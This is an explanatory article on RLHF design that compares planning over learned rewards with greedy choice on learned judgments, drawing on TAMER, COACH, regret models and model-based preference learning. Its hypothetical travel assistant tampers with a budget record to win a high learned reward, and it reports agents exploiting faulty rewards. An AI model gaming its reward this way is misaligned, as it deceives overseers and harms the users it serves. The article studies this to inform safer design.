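# Planning over learned rewards or acting greedily on learned judgments in preference-trained systems

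## Rewards, judgments and the two ways of choosing an action

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's opinions of their behaviour. It suits tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or a fair summary. People rate samples of the system's behaviour or pick the better of two. A neural network learns to predict these ratings and preferences, and its predictions guide the system's behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method from early experiments on control problems to the language model behind ChatGPT, and treats it as one of several stages in training current models.

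The predictions can guide behaviour in two ways. In one design, the network gives each step or outcome a score, called a learned reward, and the system plans by searching for the course of action with the highest total. In the other, the network scores how good an action is to take now, including its expected later effects. This score is called a learned judgment, and the system can use it without planning, either by acting greedily, which means taking the action with the highest score now, or by imitating actions that people judged good. Either network will contain errors because it learns from a limited number of fallible human verdicts, and much of the dispute between the two designs concerns what happens to those errors.

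### States, actions and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which actions earn rewards. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. Its state is the room temperature, its actions are turning the heater on or off, and its reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One workable policy turns the heater on whenever the temperature is below 70°F.

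The return is the total reward from a given moment onward. Most formulas shrink late rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts when the agent chooses an action or when training reinforces it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect of the discount factor γ using a short row of squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at one end. At γ = 0, the agent has a reason to head for the goal only from the square next to it. At γ = 1, a step away from the goal from the middle square is worth as much as a step toward it, since the agent can turn back and arrive later. At γ = 0.9, the shortest path is worth the most.

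Two functions summarise the future. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there. Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses chess to explain these terms. V is the value of a position for a player with fixed habits, Q is the value of the position together with the next move, and the advantage is what that move gains over the player's habit. For an ordinary policy, some advantages are positive and others negative, and they average to zero over the policy's own choices. Under the optimal policy, no advantage is above zero because no action can beat the best one, so the advantage measures how much expected return an action loses compared with the best one.

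An agent that knows the optimal Q-values can behave optimally by taking the action with the highest one at every step. It doesn't have to look ahead, because each Q-value already includes the expected future reward. A perfect learned judgment would be a Q-value computed from what people truly want. Planning and greedy choice would therefore lead to the same action if the scores were perfect, and any difference between them comes from errors in the scores.

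### From comparisons to scores

People are poor at giving consistent numerical rewards, so raters usually compare outputs instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

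The Bradley–Terry rule, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns many such choices into scores. It supposes that each item has a hidden score r and that the chance of a rater preferring y to z depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

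Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted choice the same. This unknown constant doesn't affect greedy choice, because the same action still has the highest score. It can change the choice of a planner that compares courses of action of different lengths, because a longer course includes the constant more times.

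Whether r is a reward or a judgment depends on what the raters were weighing, which the formula doesn't specify. Researchers usually assume that raters comparing clips of behaviour add up the reward within each clip. Under the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), raters instead weigh how far each clip departs from optimal behaviour.

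Once developers have a score, they rarely let a system chase it without limit. They start from a reference policy, the model as it was before preference training, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of movement is the KL divergence:

KL = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π_ref(a))

Here π(a) is the probability of an action under the trained policy, π_ref(a) is its probability under the reference policy, and the divergence is measured in nats. If the reference policy takes some action one time in ten and the trained policy always takes it, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The standard training objective is the expected score minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the trained policy closer to the reference policy. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far enough may exploit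 the model's weaknesses without getting any better.

### Planning at the moment of choice and planning in advance

Planning means choosing actions for their predicted total reward over several steps. An agent can plan at the moment of choice if it has a model of its environment, which predicts what each action will lead to. In forward search, as Murphy describes it, the agent lists the actions open to it, the states that might follow, the actions open there, and so on to a fixed depth. It adds up the rewards along each branch, plus an estimate of V for everything beyond the last step. It then takes the first action on the best branch, observes the result and searches again.

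If each step offers ten actions with one known result each, a search six steps deep has a million branches, so practical systems sample them. Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo uses, mostly explores moves that look promising. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names MuZero and PlaNet, two systems that learn their own model of the environment, as notable planners of this kind.

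An agent can also plan in advance. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes planning at decision time from background planning, in which the agent uses its model during training to improve a policy or a value function. When the agent later has to make a decision, it follows the policy without planning again. Murphy describes this as amortizing the planning, as a business spreads a large cost over later years.

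Textbooks tend to reserve the word "planning" for methods with an explicit model. A wider sense that includes training on long-run reward is more useful for a comparison with greedy judgment, because such training has the same effect without a model. If an action tends to precede a large reward ten steps later, training makes that action more probable, and the trained network repeats it without search.

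When an agent plans affects how well it performs. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that decision-time planning did worse than background planning in their classical forms, but did as well or better in their modern forms when the agent had to learn its model or transfer to a new task. With either kind of planning, the agent tries to maximize its total reward under whatever reward function it has.

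Greedy choice also comes in two versions. In the first, a system scores the available actions and takes the top one. Best-of-n sampling, for example, draws several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. In the second, developers use myopic training, which reinforces each action only for its own score, not for later scores.

The two ways of choosing an action hardly differ in the most common form of RLHF for language models. Lambert notes that the prompt serves as the state, the entire reply counts as one action, and the episode ends there. With only one step, there are no later rewards to add up. The difference appears when an action changes what the system can do next, as in a long conversation or a task that involves using software.

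### A travel assistant with three first moves

Suppose an AI assistant has to book a flight for an employee. It can book the requested flight immediately (A), keep searching and then book a cheaper one (D), or alter the budget record and then book an expensive flight, which the learned reward wrongly scores as a success (B). The last column gives an overseer's judgment of each first move. The overseer is the person or system whose ratings supply the scores.

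| First move | Second move | Learned reward | True reward | Far-sighted judgment of the first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: book the requested flight | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: search on | book a cheaper flight | 0, then 2 | 0, then 2 | 1.8 |
| B: alter the budget record | book an expensive flight | 0, then 3 | 0, then −2 | −0.5 |

A planner with no discounting compares totals of 1, 2 and 3, and chooses B, whose true result is −2. This is reward hacking, getting a high score through behaviour the designers did not want. It is multi-step because the altered record and the expensive booking produce the reward of 3 only in combination. A tree search would find B by comparing three sums, while a policy in training would learn it more slowly, after finding it by trial and error and having both steps reinforced by the final 3.

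The learned rewards for A, D and B are 1, 0 and 0, so a greedy choice on them takes A. This is safe but forgoes the cheaper flight, and its true total is 1. The overseer's far-sighted judgments of the same actions are 1, 1.8 and −0.5, so a greedy choice on them takes D, which has a true total of 2. The judgments are not exact, since the true totals for D and B are 2 and −2, but they rank the best action first, which is enough for a greedy choice to select it.

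The result now depends on the overseer's scores. If the overseer misses the benefit of further search and scores D at 0.5, the system chooses A and loses 1 point. If the overseer is deceived by the altered record and scores B at 2.5, the system chooses B and gets the same −2 as the planner. Greedy choice therefore doesn't protect against misjudging the action itself, but it changes which mistake leads to altering the record. The planner alters the record if the learned reward overrates the final booking, even when nobody would approve of the alteration. The greedy system does so only if the score for altering the record is itself too high, by more than 2.3 points in this case. Whether such mistakes are rarer in practice is an empirical question that the example cannot settle.

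Making the planner less patient does not fix the problem, because no discount factor γ makes it choose D. A is worth 1, D is worth 2γ and B is worth 3γ, so B is worth more than D whenever γ is above zero. The planner takes A when γ is below 1/3 and B when γ is above 1/3, and the two tie at exactly 1/3.

The reason is that discounting depends only on delay, and here the honest and dishonest gains arrive equally late. If the tampering took one step longer, B would be worth 3γ², and any γ between 1/2 and 2/3 would select D. But a designer could rely on that only by knowing in advance how long the exploits and the worthwhile projects take.

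In the example as it stands, a short horizon removes both the exploit and the benefit, so foresight must come from the judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the same tradeoff in terms of credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. Training on long-run reward leaves that problem to the agent, while myopic training leaves it to the user, who also becomes responsible for spotting harmful long-term consequences. According to *MONA* (2025), designers can adjust how much of an agent's foresight comes from optimization and how much from an overseer's approval.

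### Three tests

The comparison between the designs turns on overoptimization, capability and predictability.

Overoptimization means pushing a learned score so high that true quality falls. Leike and colleagues reproduce a clear case from Atari games. Experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score under the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed. The test for each design is how badly it exploits errors of this kind. In the travel example, that determines whether the agent ends at −2 or somewhere else.

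Capability is how much a design achieves when its scores are sound. In the example, it is the gap between A's 1 and D's 2. It matters most when the best action looks wrong to the judges. Leike and colleagues cite AlphaGo's Move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game. A planner can find such a move if its reward correctly identifies a win, while a greedy system needs a judge who already sees why the move is good.

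Predictability is how well people can tell beforehand what the system will do. Leike and colleagues see it as an advantage of learned rewards that people can inspect the objective separately from the behaviour. In the travel example, though, people could predict B from the learned rewards only if it had occurred to them that the budget record could be altered. The judgments show the assistant's choice directly, but only for the next step and only for the actions that somebody has thought to score.

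## What human feedback measures and how far ahead to add it up

Human feedback doesn't come labelled as a reward or a judgment, as the numbers in the travel example did. Suppose a trainer presses a "good" key as a robot turns toward a door. The key press could be a reward of one point, which the robot should add to whatever it earns later. It could also be a judgment that turning was the right move because the door lies that way. If it is a judgment, it already includes the value of reaching the door, so a robot that adds up such presses counts that value several times.

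Researchers ran into this problem when they let people train simple agents in real time by pressing keys to praise or punish them. Their experiments are small, but they directly test how far ahead an agent should add up human feedback.

### Taking the action with the best predicted rating

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, is a framework that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed in the late 2000s. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe its three parts. The first deals with reaction time: people press the key a fraction of a second late, so TAMER spreads each press over the agent's most recent actions. The second fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's rating of action a in state s. The third chooses the action with the highest predicted rating:

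a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

Later ratings play no part in this choice, so TAMER in effect uses a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone call the ratings "human reward", but TAMER treats them as a learned judgment. A greedy agent can reach a distant goal only if the trainer had the goal in mind when rating each step. Acting greedily makes learning easier because the agent only has to predict ratings, but the trainer has to micromanage the agent's behaviour and can't simply reward it for reaching the goal.

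*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) tested this dependence with simulated trainers on a 10-by-10 grid. One trainer gave the immediate reward for each step, another gave 1 for the correct action and 0 for any other, and a third gave the action's advantage. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards because it relies on feedback that already accounts for later consequences. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates long-run return from immediate feedback, did well with all three. But the simulated trainers were perfectly consistent, and the paper cites behavioural evidence that people don't typically give immediate rewards.

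### Ratings that depend on the learner

TAMER also assumes that a given action in a given state deserves the same rating throughout training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, a safe detour.

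All participants saw the same first step in that third round, but their mean rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. They were apparently comparing the step with what they had come to expect from the dog.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as the advantage of an action under the learner's current policy. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 0, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5 and gets praise. Once the learner has settled on the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5 and gets criticism. Praise for the best action fades to zero as the learner adopts it, because an action can't be better than a policy that always takes it.

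The dog experiment only partly fits this model. If the ratings were exact advantages, an alright dog that repeated itself should have scored about zero, and a good dog that got worse should have scored lowest. Instead, the alright dog had the lowest mean, though its difference from the good dog was not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence against fixed ratings, but weaker evidence that people's ratings measure advantage.

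Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), who ran a TAMER study with 561 museum visitors, note in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that trainers in several earlier studies gave plenty of feedback at first and very little later. The advantage model predicts this decline, but tired trainers would also give less feedback.

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this model is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It has no model of the ratings and adjusts the policy directly:

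change in θ = α · f · ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the step size and f is the trainer's feedback. Positive feedback makes the action more probable, and negative feedback makes it less probable. If the feedback is the advantage, these updates move the policy toward a local optimum of long-run return. The algorithm does not need to add up later feedback because, as with TAMER, the trainer has already taken the action's later consequences into account.

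The two algorithms performed differently in a trial where one author used a game controller to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball. The robot learned each behaviour in under two minutes with COACH. With TAMER, it learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget earlier lessons.

In one scenario, the trainer taught the TAMER robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it drove off. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of how good staying was, which fell below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The trial had only one trainer, who was also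 an author, so it illustrates this mechanism better than it measures how often the problem arises.

Shah and colleagues point out that the original version of COACH ignores the discount factor and can settle on a poor policy when delay matters. They proved that their variant, which multiplies feedback by γ once for every step since the start of the episode, converges under all three kinds of feedback they considered.

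### Positive circuits

A planner treats ratings as rewards and adds them up, which is risky if people rate generously. Knox and Stone found such generosity in data from two earlier TAMER studies. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents never learned to clear ten lines a game gave more positive than negative feedback.

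Suppose an agent stands in a corridor five steps from the exit. The trainer gives +1 for each step toward the exit and −0.5 for each step back. Walking straight out earns 5 and ends the task. Stepping forward and back earns 0.5 per lap, so 100 laps earn 50, and the agent can still walk out afterwards and collect the 5. Without discounting, another lap always adds to the total reward, so the agent never leaves, even though the trainer rated every step sensibly. A greedy agent would have walked straight out.

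Knox and Stone use the term "positive circuits" for loops that yield a net positive reward each time around. A larger finite reward for leaving such a loop won't make an undiscounted planner leave, because the total reward from repeating the loop grows without limit.

Discounting helps only if it is heavy enough. One step from the exit, the agent can leave for a reward of 1. It can also step back and then forward twice, which is worth −0.5 + γ + γ². At γ = 0.7 the detour is worth 0.69, so the agent leaves. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 1.21, so the agent turns back, and it faces the same choice every time it returns.

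This may explain a pattern Knox and Stone noticed in earlier work. Researchers who write a reward function by hand rarely use a discount factor below 0.9, but those who trained agents on human feedback had used values such as 0.7 and 0.75. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away was still discounted to about 13% of its value.

Knox and Stone ran the first systematic test in 2012, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They took rating models that 19 people had produced while training TAMER agents on "mountain car", a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They kept each rating model fixed and trained new agents on it with discount factors from 0 to 1.

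At γ = 1, agents trained on all 19 models ended with the worst possible performance, failing to reach the goal within the 400-step limit. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the 19. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and all five went in circles. Every model's predicted ratings per episode were higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the agents were collecting more predicted approval while doing worse at the task. The rating models stayed the same, so the longer horizon was enough to produce this overoptimization.

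But the 19 trainers had rated greedy agents, and they might have rated far-sighted ones differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people each trained an agent live at a single discount factor. The agent had to cross a grid of 30 squares, and the shortest path took 19 moves. Training stopped once the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The share of agents that reached the goal all five times was significantly lower at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0, and lower still at γ = 1. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant, but with seven to ten people at each setting, the experiment could have detected only large effects.

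The trainers tried to adapt. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than praise, and one person who trained an agent at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But this was rarely enough to prevent positive circuits. The final rating model contained at least one in 35 of the 42 cases, including half of the cases in which the trainer had been mostly negative.

### Tasks that never end

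Positive circuits are harmful because finishing the task ends the praise. A year later, Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* removed the ending. When the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start, and its later ratings still counted toward the value of its earlier moves. In the corridor, such an agent earns +1 per step by repeatedly walking out, but averages only +0.25 per step by pacing back and forth. Generally positive feedback does no harm here, because adding the same constant to every reward in a task with no end leaves the best policy unchanged.

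The longer 2014 account gives the results for 107 trainers. Agents performed about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and those at γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time people had successfully trained a far-sighted agent with live feedback alone.

Two further tests showed that some far-sighted agents had learned where the goal was, while the short-sighted agents had learned only a route. In the first, the researchers took the agents that had learned the route and started them from ten squares off the best path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from every one of these squares. In the second, the researchers blocked the best path two squares before the goal, so agents had to find another way round. Nine of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 succeeded, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

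These agents had an advantage that few real systems share, a planner that knew the rules of the grid and updated its estimate for all 30 squares about 40 times per move. Larger problems call for planners that concentrate on states near the agent, such as tree search. When Knox and Stone used such a planner on the same never-ending task, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that positive ratings again caused the delay by making squares the agent had already visited look better than unexplored ones, whose estimated value was still zero.

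In a last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. In the version of this task that ended at the goal or the pit, more agents reached the goal ten times with the weaker planner than with the nearly perfect one. Knox and Stone think the weaker planner was less likely to find the circuits. When the learned reward is wrong, a weaker planner can do less damage than a stronger one.

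They advised using myopic learning for practical applications and treating far-sighted learning as a research goal. They based this advice on task performance, not on the separate argument that myopic training is safer.

### Two models of what a comparison means

Most preference training now uses comparisons instead of key presses, but comparisons raise the same question: do raters weigh the rewards inside each clip or the quality of the decisions? Each reading gives a formula for the chance that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

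partial return: P = logistic(Σ r in clip 1 − Σ r in clip 2)

regret: P = logistic(Σ A* in clip 1 − Σ A* in clip 2)

The logistic function is the curve used in the Bradley–Terry rule. Partial return is the total reward within a clip. A* is the optimal advantage, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Regret is the negative of the sum of these advantages over a clip, so it measures the expected return lost through suboptimal actions.

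When actions have predictable results, there is another way to write regret:

regret = V*(start) − (Σ r + V*(end))

V* is the return an optimal policy would get from a state. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal, and compare two clips, one of two steps toward the goal and one of two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that raters will split evenly. The clip toward the goal has zero regret, while the other has a regret of 4 because the agent has used two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started, so the regret model predicts that about 98% of raters will prefer the clip toward the goal.

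Knox and colleagues, who proposed the regret model in 2022, give another example with a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one clip, the car heads straight for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most people would surely prefer the second clip, but the first has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash, while the scrape lowers the second clip's return.

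The 2022 paper collected human preferences about behaviour in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. It also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the right optimal policies. Preferences based on partial return don't always allow this, for example when every clip is a single step.

For the regret model to hold, however, raters must recognise good decisions, which is harder in a field they don't know well, and they must ignore luck. A rater who prefers the clip in which someone buys a winning lottery ticket is judging the outcome, so the regret model would wrongly treat buying the ticket as the better decision.

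### Mistaking advantage for reward

If the regret model is right, many developers have misinterpreted the scores their systems learn. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. Both models lead to the same training procedure, which fits a score to each step of a clip. If raters judge by regret, these scores approximate the optimal advantage, even if developers call them rewards. Developers who then plan over these scores are treating a learned judgment as a learned reward.

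With perfect scores, this mistake does no harm to the final behaviour. The reason is a simple theorem: if the highest reward available in every state is exactly 0, greedy choice is optimal. No series of such rewards can add up to more than 0, and an agent that takes a 0 at every step achieves that total. The best possible future is therefore worth 0 from every state, and it drops out of the calculation:

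Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · 0 = r(s, a)

By definition, the highest optimal advantage in every state is zero. A planner that uses exact optimal advantages as rewards therefore chooses the same actions as a greedy agent, so the planning only adds computation. The discount factor makes no difference because it multiplies the best achievable future return, which is zero.

A learned advantage has errors, and its highest value in a state may not be 0. Suppose the best action in each state scores +0.1. An undiscounted planner can then gain 0.1 with every step, so it avoids finishing, as the agent in the corridor did. If the best action scores −0.1 instead, every extra step lowers the planner's total, so it will end the task even when it ought to carry on. It may also accept a bad ending, because quitting through an action that scores −0.5 gives a higher total than taking six more steps at −0.1. A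 greedy agent makes neither mistake, because adding the same amount to every action's score in a state doesn't change which action scores highest.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 90 small grid worlds. They generated artificial preferences from the regret model and varied the number of preferences, clip length and noise level, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run, they compared choosing greedily on the learned scores with planning over them. They hypothesized that the planner will never finish if the best loop (a path that returns to its starting point) has a positive total score, and will always finish if that total is negative. Which method does better then depends on whether finishing is the right thing to do.

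The two methods performed differently in only 75 of the 1,080 runs, and 73 of those fitted the hypothesis. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. So planning on mislabelled advantages usually did no harm in these small worlds, and loops explained nearly all the cases where it mattered. A planner's bias can also happen to correct an error in the scores, and then planning does better than greedy choice. The authors still advise developers to be wary, because nobody has worked out what determines whether the best loop is positive or negative.

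A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task ends, with each later step worth 0. This gives the scores a fixed reference point, which comparisons alone can't provide. In 30 grid worlds, such clips moved the highest score in each state closer to 0.

The work also suggests why methods that assume raters judge by partial return have done so well, even if raters don't. Advantages make helpful rewards because they show the agent immediately whether it has just made a mistake. In a test across 100 grid worlds, Q-learning agents learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward.

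### Chat models and a discount factor of zero

Knox and colleagues apply the same argument to chat models such as ChatGPT. In a conversation with many turns, treating each reply as a complete task amounts to a discount factor of 0.

Choosing each reply only for its own score is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because an early reply can affect everything that follows. When each clip contains only one reply, human comparisons don't determine how much later turns should count, because the partial-return model learns the same scores for any discount factor.

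If the score is an advantage, it already includes the effect of a reply on the rest of the conversation, so choosing replies greedily is correct and the discount factor is irrelevant. Developers could keep the same code and change only their account of what it does. Generating a reply word by word is a separate matter, since the user sees and responds only to the finished text.

This account depends on whether raters look ahead. A rater who prefers a confident answer over a clarifying question may be considering only how satisfying the next message is. If so, the score is neither a proper reward nor a far-sighted judgment, and a greedy system will be as short-sighted as the rater. One response is to train on whole conversations.

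### Why learn a reward at all

If people's feedback is closer to a judgment than to a reward, the simplest approach is to learn the judgment and act on it. Direct preference optimization takes a similar shortcut by training the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Knox and colleagues still see two reasons to learn a reward. A learned reward may carry over better when the world changes, and it lets a system improve by learning from the long-term results of its own actions.

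The first reason is that an action's advantage depends on both what people want and what the action leads to. If someone blocks a road, the old advantage of driving down it is wrong, even though people still want the same things. A reward for arriving remains correct, and a planner can use it to find another route, as nine of the 19 far-sighted agents did in the blocked grid. But learning a reward from regret-based comparisons is difficult because the optimal advantage depends on the reward, so training has to re-estimate the advantage each time the reward estimate changes. Doing this for tasks as complex as conversation is an open research problem.

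A rater's judgment also reflects what the rater believes about the world, and that belief may be false. Suppose a rater thinks a bridge is closed and prefers a clip of a car taking a long detour to one of a car driving toward the bridge. A system that treats this judgment as correct learns that driving toward the bridge is bad. It can't distinguish a dislike of the bridge from a mistaken belief about it, so it will keep taking the detour even if it has data showing that the bridge is open.

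Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a third model of comparisons to separate goals from beliefs. They suppose that a rater adds up the reward in a clip and then adds an estimate of the return still to come from its final state:

bootstrapped return = Σ r + estimated V(end)

The rater's estimate can be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, if people choose in this way, a system can recover a reward function that matches their goals even when their beliefs are false. If people instead choose based on summed advantages, recovering it requires their beliefs to be correct. In the bridge example, a system that had recovered the rater's goals could combine them with its own knowledge that the bridge is open, and drive across.

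## Planning against a learned reward with a learned model of the world

A car needs a reward that matches the rater's goals and a model of the world in which the bridge is open to choose the open bridge. In the full planning design, a system learns the reward from people's comparisons and learns the model, called a dynamics model or a world model, from experience. Most of the work concerns simulated robots, where mistakes do little harm and researchers can check the true reward.

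### The planning loop

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, built a system of this kind for simulated robot arms. Its loop has six steps:

1. The robot acts, and the system records its actions and their results.
2. An overseer compares pairs of short clips from the record, and a reward network learns to predict the choices under the Bradley–Terry rule.
3. A dynamics network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.
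4. The planner draws many action sequences at random, and the dynamics network predicts the states that each would produce.
5. The reward network scores every imagined step. The planner adds up the scores, plus an estimated value for everything after the last step, and searches further around the best sequences.
6. The robot carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, observes what really happens and plans again.

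Engineers call this model predictive control. Planning again after every action limits the harm from a poor prediction about a distant step, because the robot will have seen the real state by the time it gets there. Replanning doesn't help if the same error affects each new search.

A learned model of the world lets a system try out many actions without performing them. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) found that robots with a learned dynamics model needed far fewer real interactions to learn people's preferences. The model could also generate varied clips for people to compare, so a robot didn't have to act them out.

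### The 2017 system that had no world model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the best-known early work, trained a policy by trial and error, without a dynamics model. The policy learned to collect as much reward as possible, which is a form of planning in advance, and the reward was learned from people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. In simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons produced results nearly as good as training on the true reward. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

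The game or simulator produced every state this policy reached, so the policy could exploit errors in the reward but not in a dynamics model. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, and the reward network captured only part of the goal in Pong. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same volley endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked better, because people could judge the new behaviour as it appeared.

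### Why a search finds errors

Suppose two plans are each worth 10, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the higher estimate. That estimate is 9 one time in four, when both are low, and 11 otherwise, so it averages 10.5. With a hundred such plans, the highest estimate is almost certain to be 11.

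Here the planner is overoptimistic but loses nothing, because all the plans are equally good. Now suppose one plan is worth 10 and its estimate is exact, while every rival is worth 8 and its estimate has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A rival looks better than the good plan only if its error exceeds 2, which happens about 2% of the time. With a hundred rivals and independent errors, at least one looks better about 90% of the time, and the planner then loses 2 points. The loss becomes more likely because searching more plans gives more chances to find a large error, even though each estimate is as accurate as before.

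Greedy choice has the same bias when it picks from many scored options, as in best-of-n sampling. But a planner usually has far more options, such as the million sequences in a six-step search, and each of its estimates combines errors from several steps. If the errors at each step are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the six-step total has a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the same error repeats at every step, it is 6. However, similar plans share most of their errors, so a million sequences have far fewer than a million independent errors.

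### Errors in the reward and errors in the dynamics

The Pong agents exploited a faulty reward in a correctly simulated game. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the opposite case with a maze, where the reward for reaching the goal is correct but the learned dynamics model is wrong. The model predicts that an agent can pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven, so the plan fails in the real maze.

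For any plan, the two kinds of error add up to the total overestimate:

overestimate = [V(T̂, R̂) − V(T̂, R)] + [V(T̂, R) − V(T, R)]

Here T and R are the true dynamics and reward, T̂ and R̂ are the learned ones, and V is the plan's expected return. The first bracket is the reward error and the second is the dynamics error. But the first also depends on T̂, because the reward network scores the states that the dynamics model predicts.

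Errors in the dynamics model and the reward network can combine. Suppose the dynamics model lets the agent stop inside a wall. No one has compared clips of an agent inside a wall, so the reward network's score for that state is arbitrary. If the score happens to be high, the planner will steer the agent into the wall and try to keep it there. This would not happen if either model were correct, because correct dynamics would exclude the state and a correct reward would not favor it.

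Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues split the loss in this way in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for a system that must learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They proved that both parts depend on how well the records cover the best policy. Their method, Sim-OPRL, collects comparisons of simulated clips from policies that might be the best. The bound on the reward part then no longer depends on coverage, but the bound on the dynamics part still does.

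More comparisons can't reduce the loss caused by a poor dynamics model. In their analysis, if dynamics error alone causes a loss of ε_T and the target for total loss is ε, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/(ε − ε_T)². With a target of 20, raising ε_T from 0 to 10 quadruples the number of comparisons, and raising ε_T from 0 to 15 multiplies it by 16. If ε_T is above 20, the bound doesn't guarantee the target for any number of comparisons.

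In a sepsis treatment simulation, Sim-OPRL reached the target with about 225 comparisons, while the best method that used only recorded clips needed about 642. A method that could also try policies in the true simulator needed only 75, which shows how much accurate dynamics can help.

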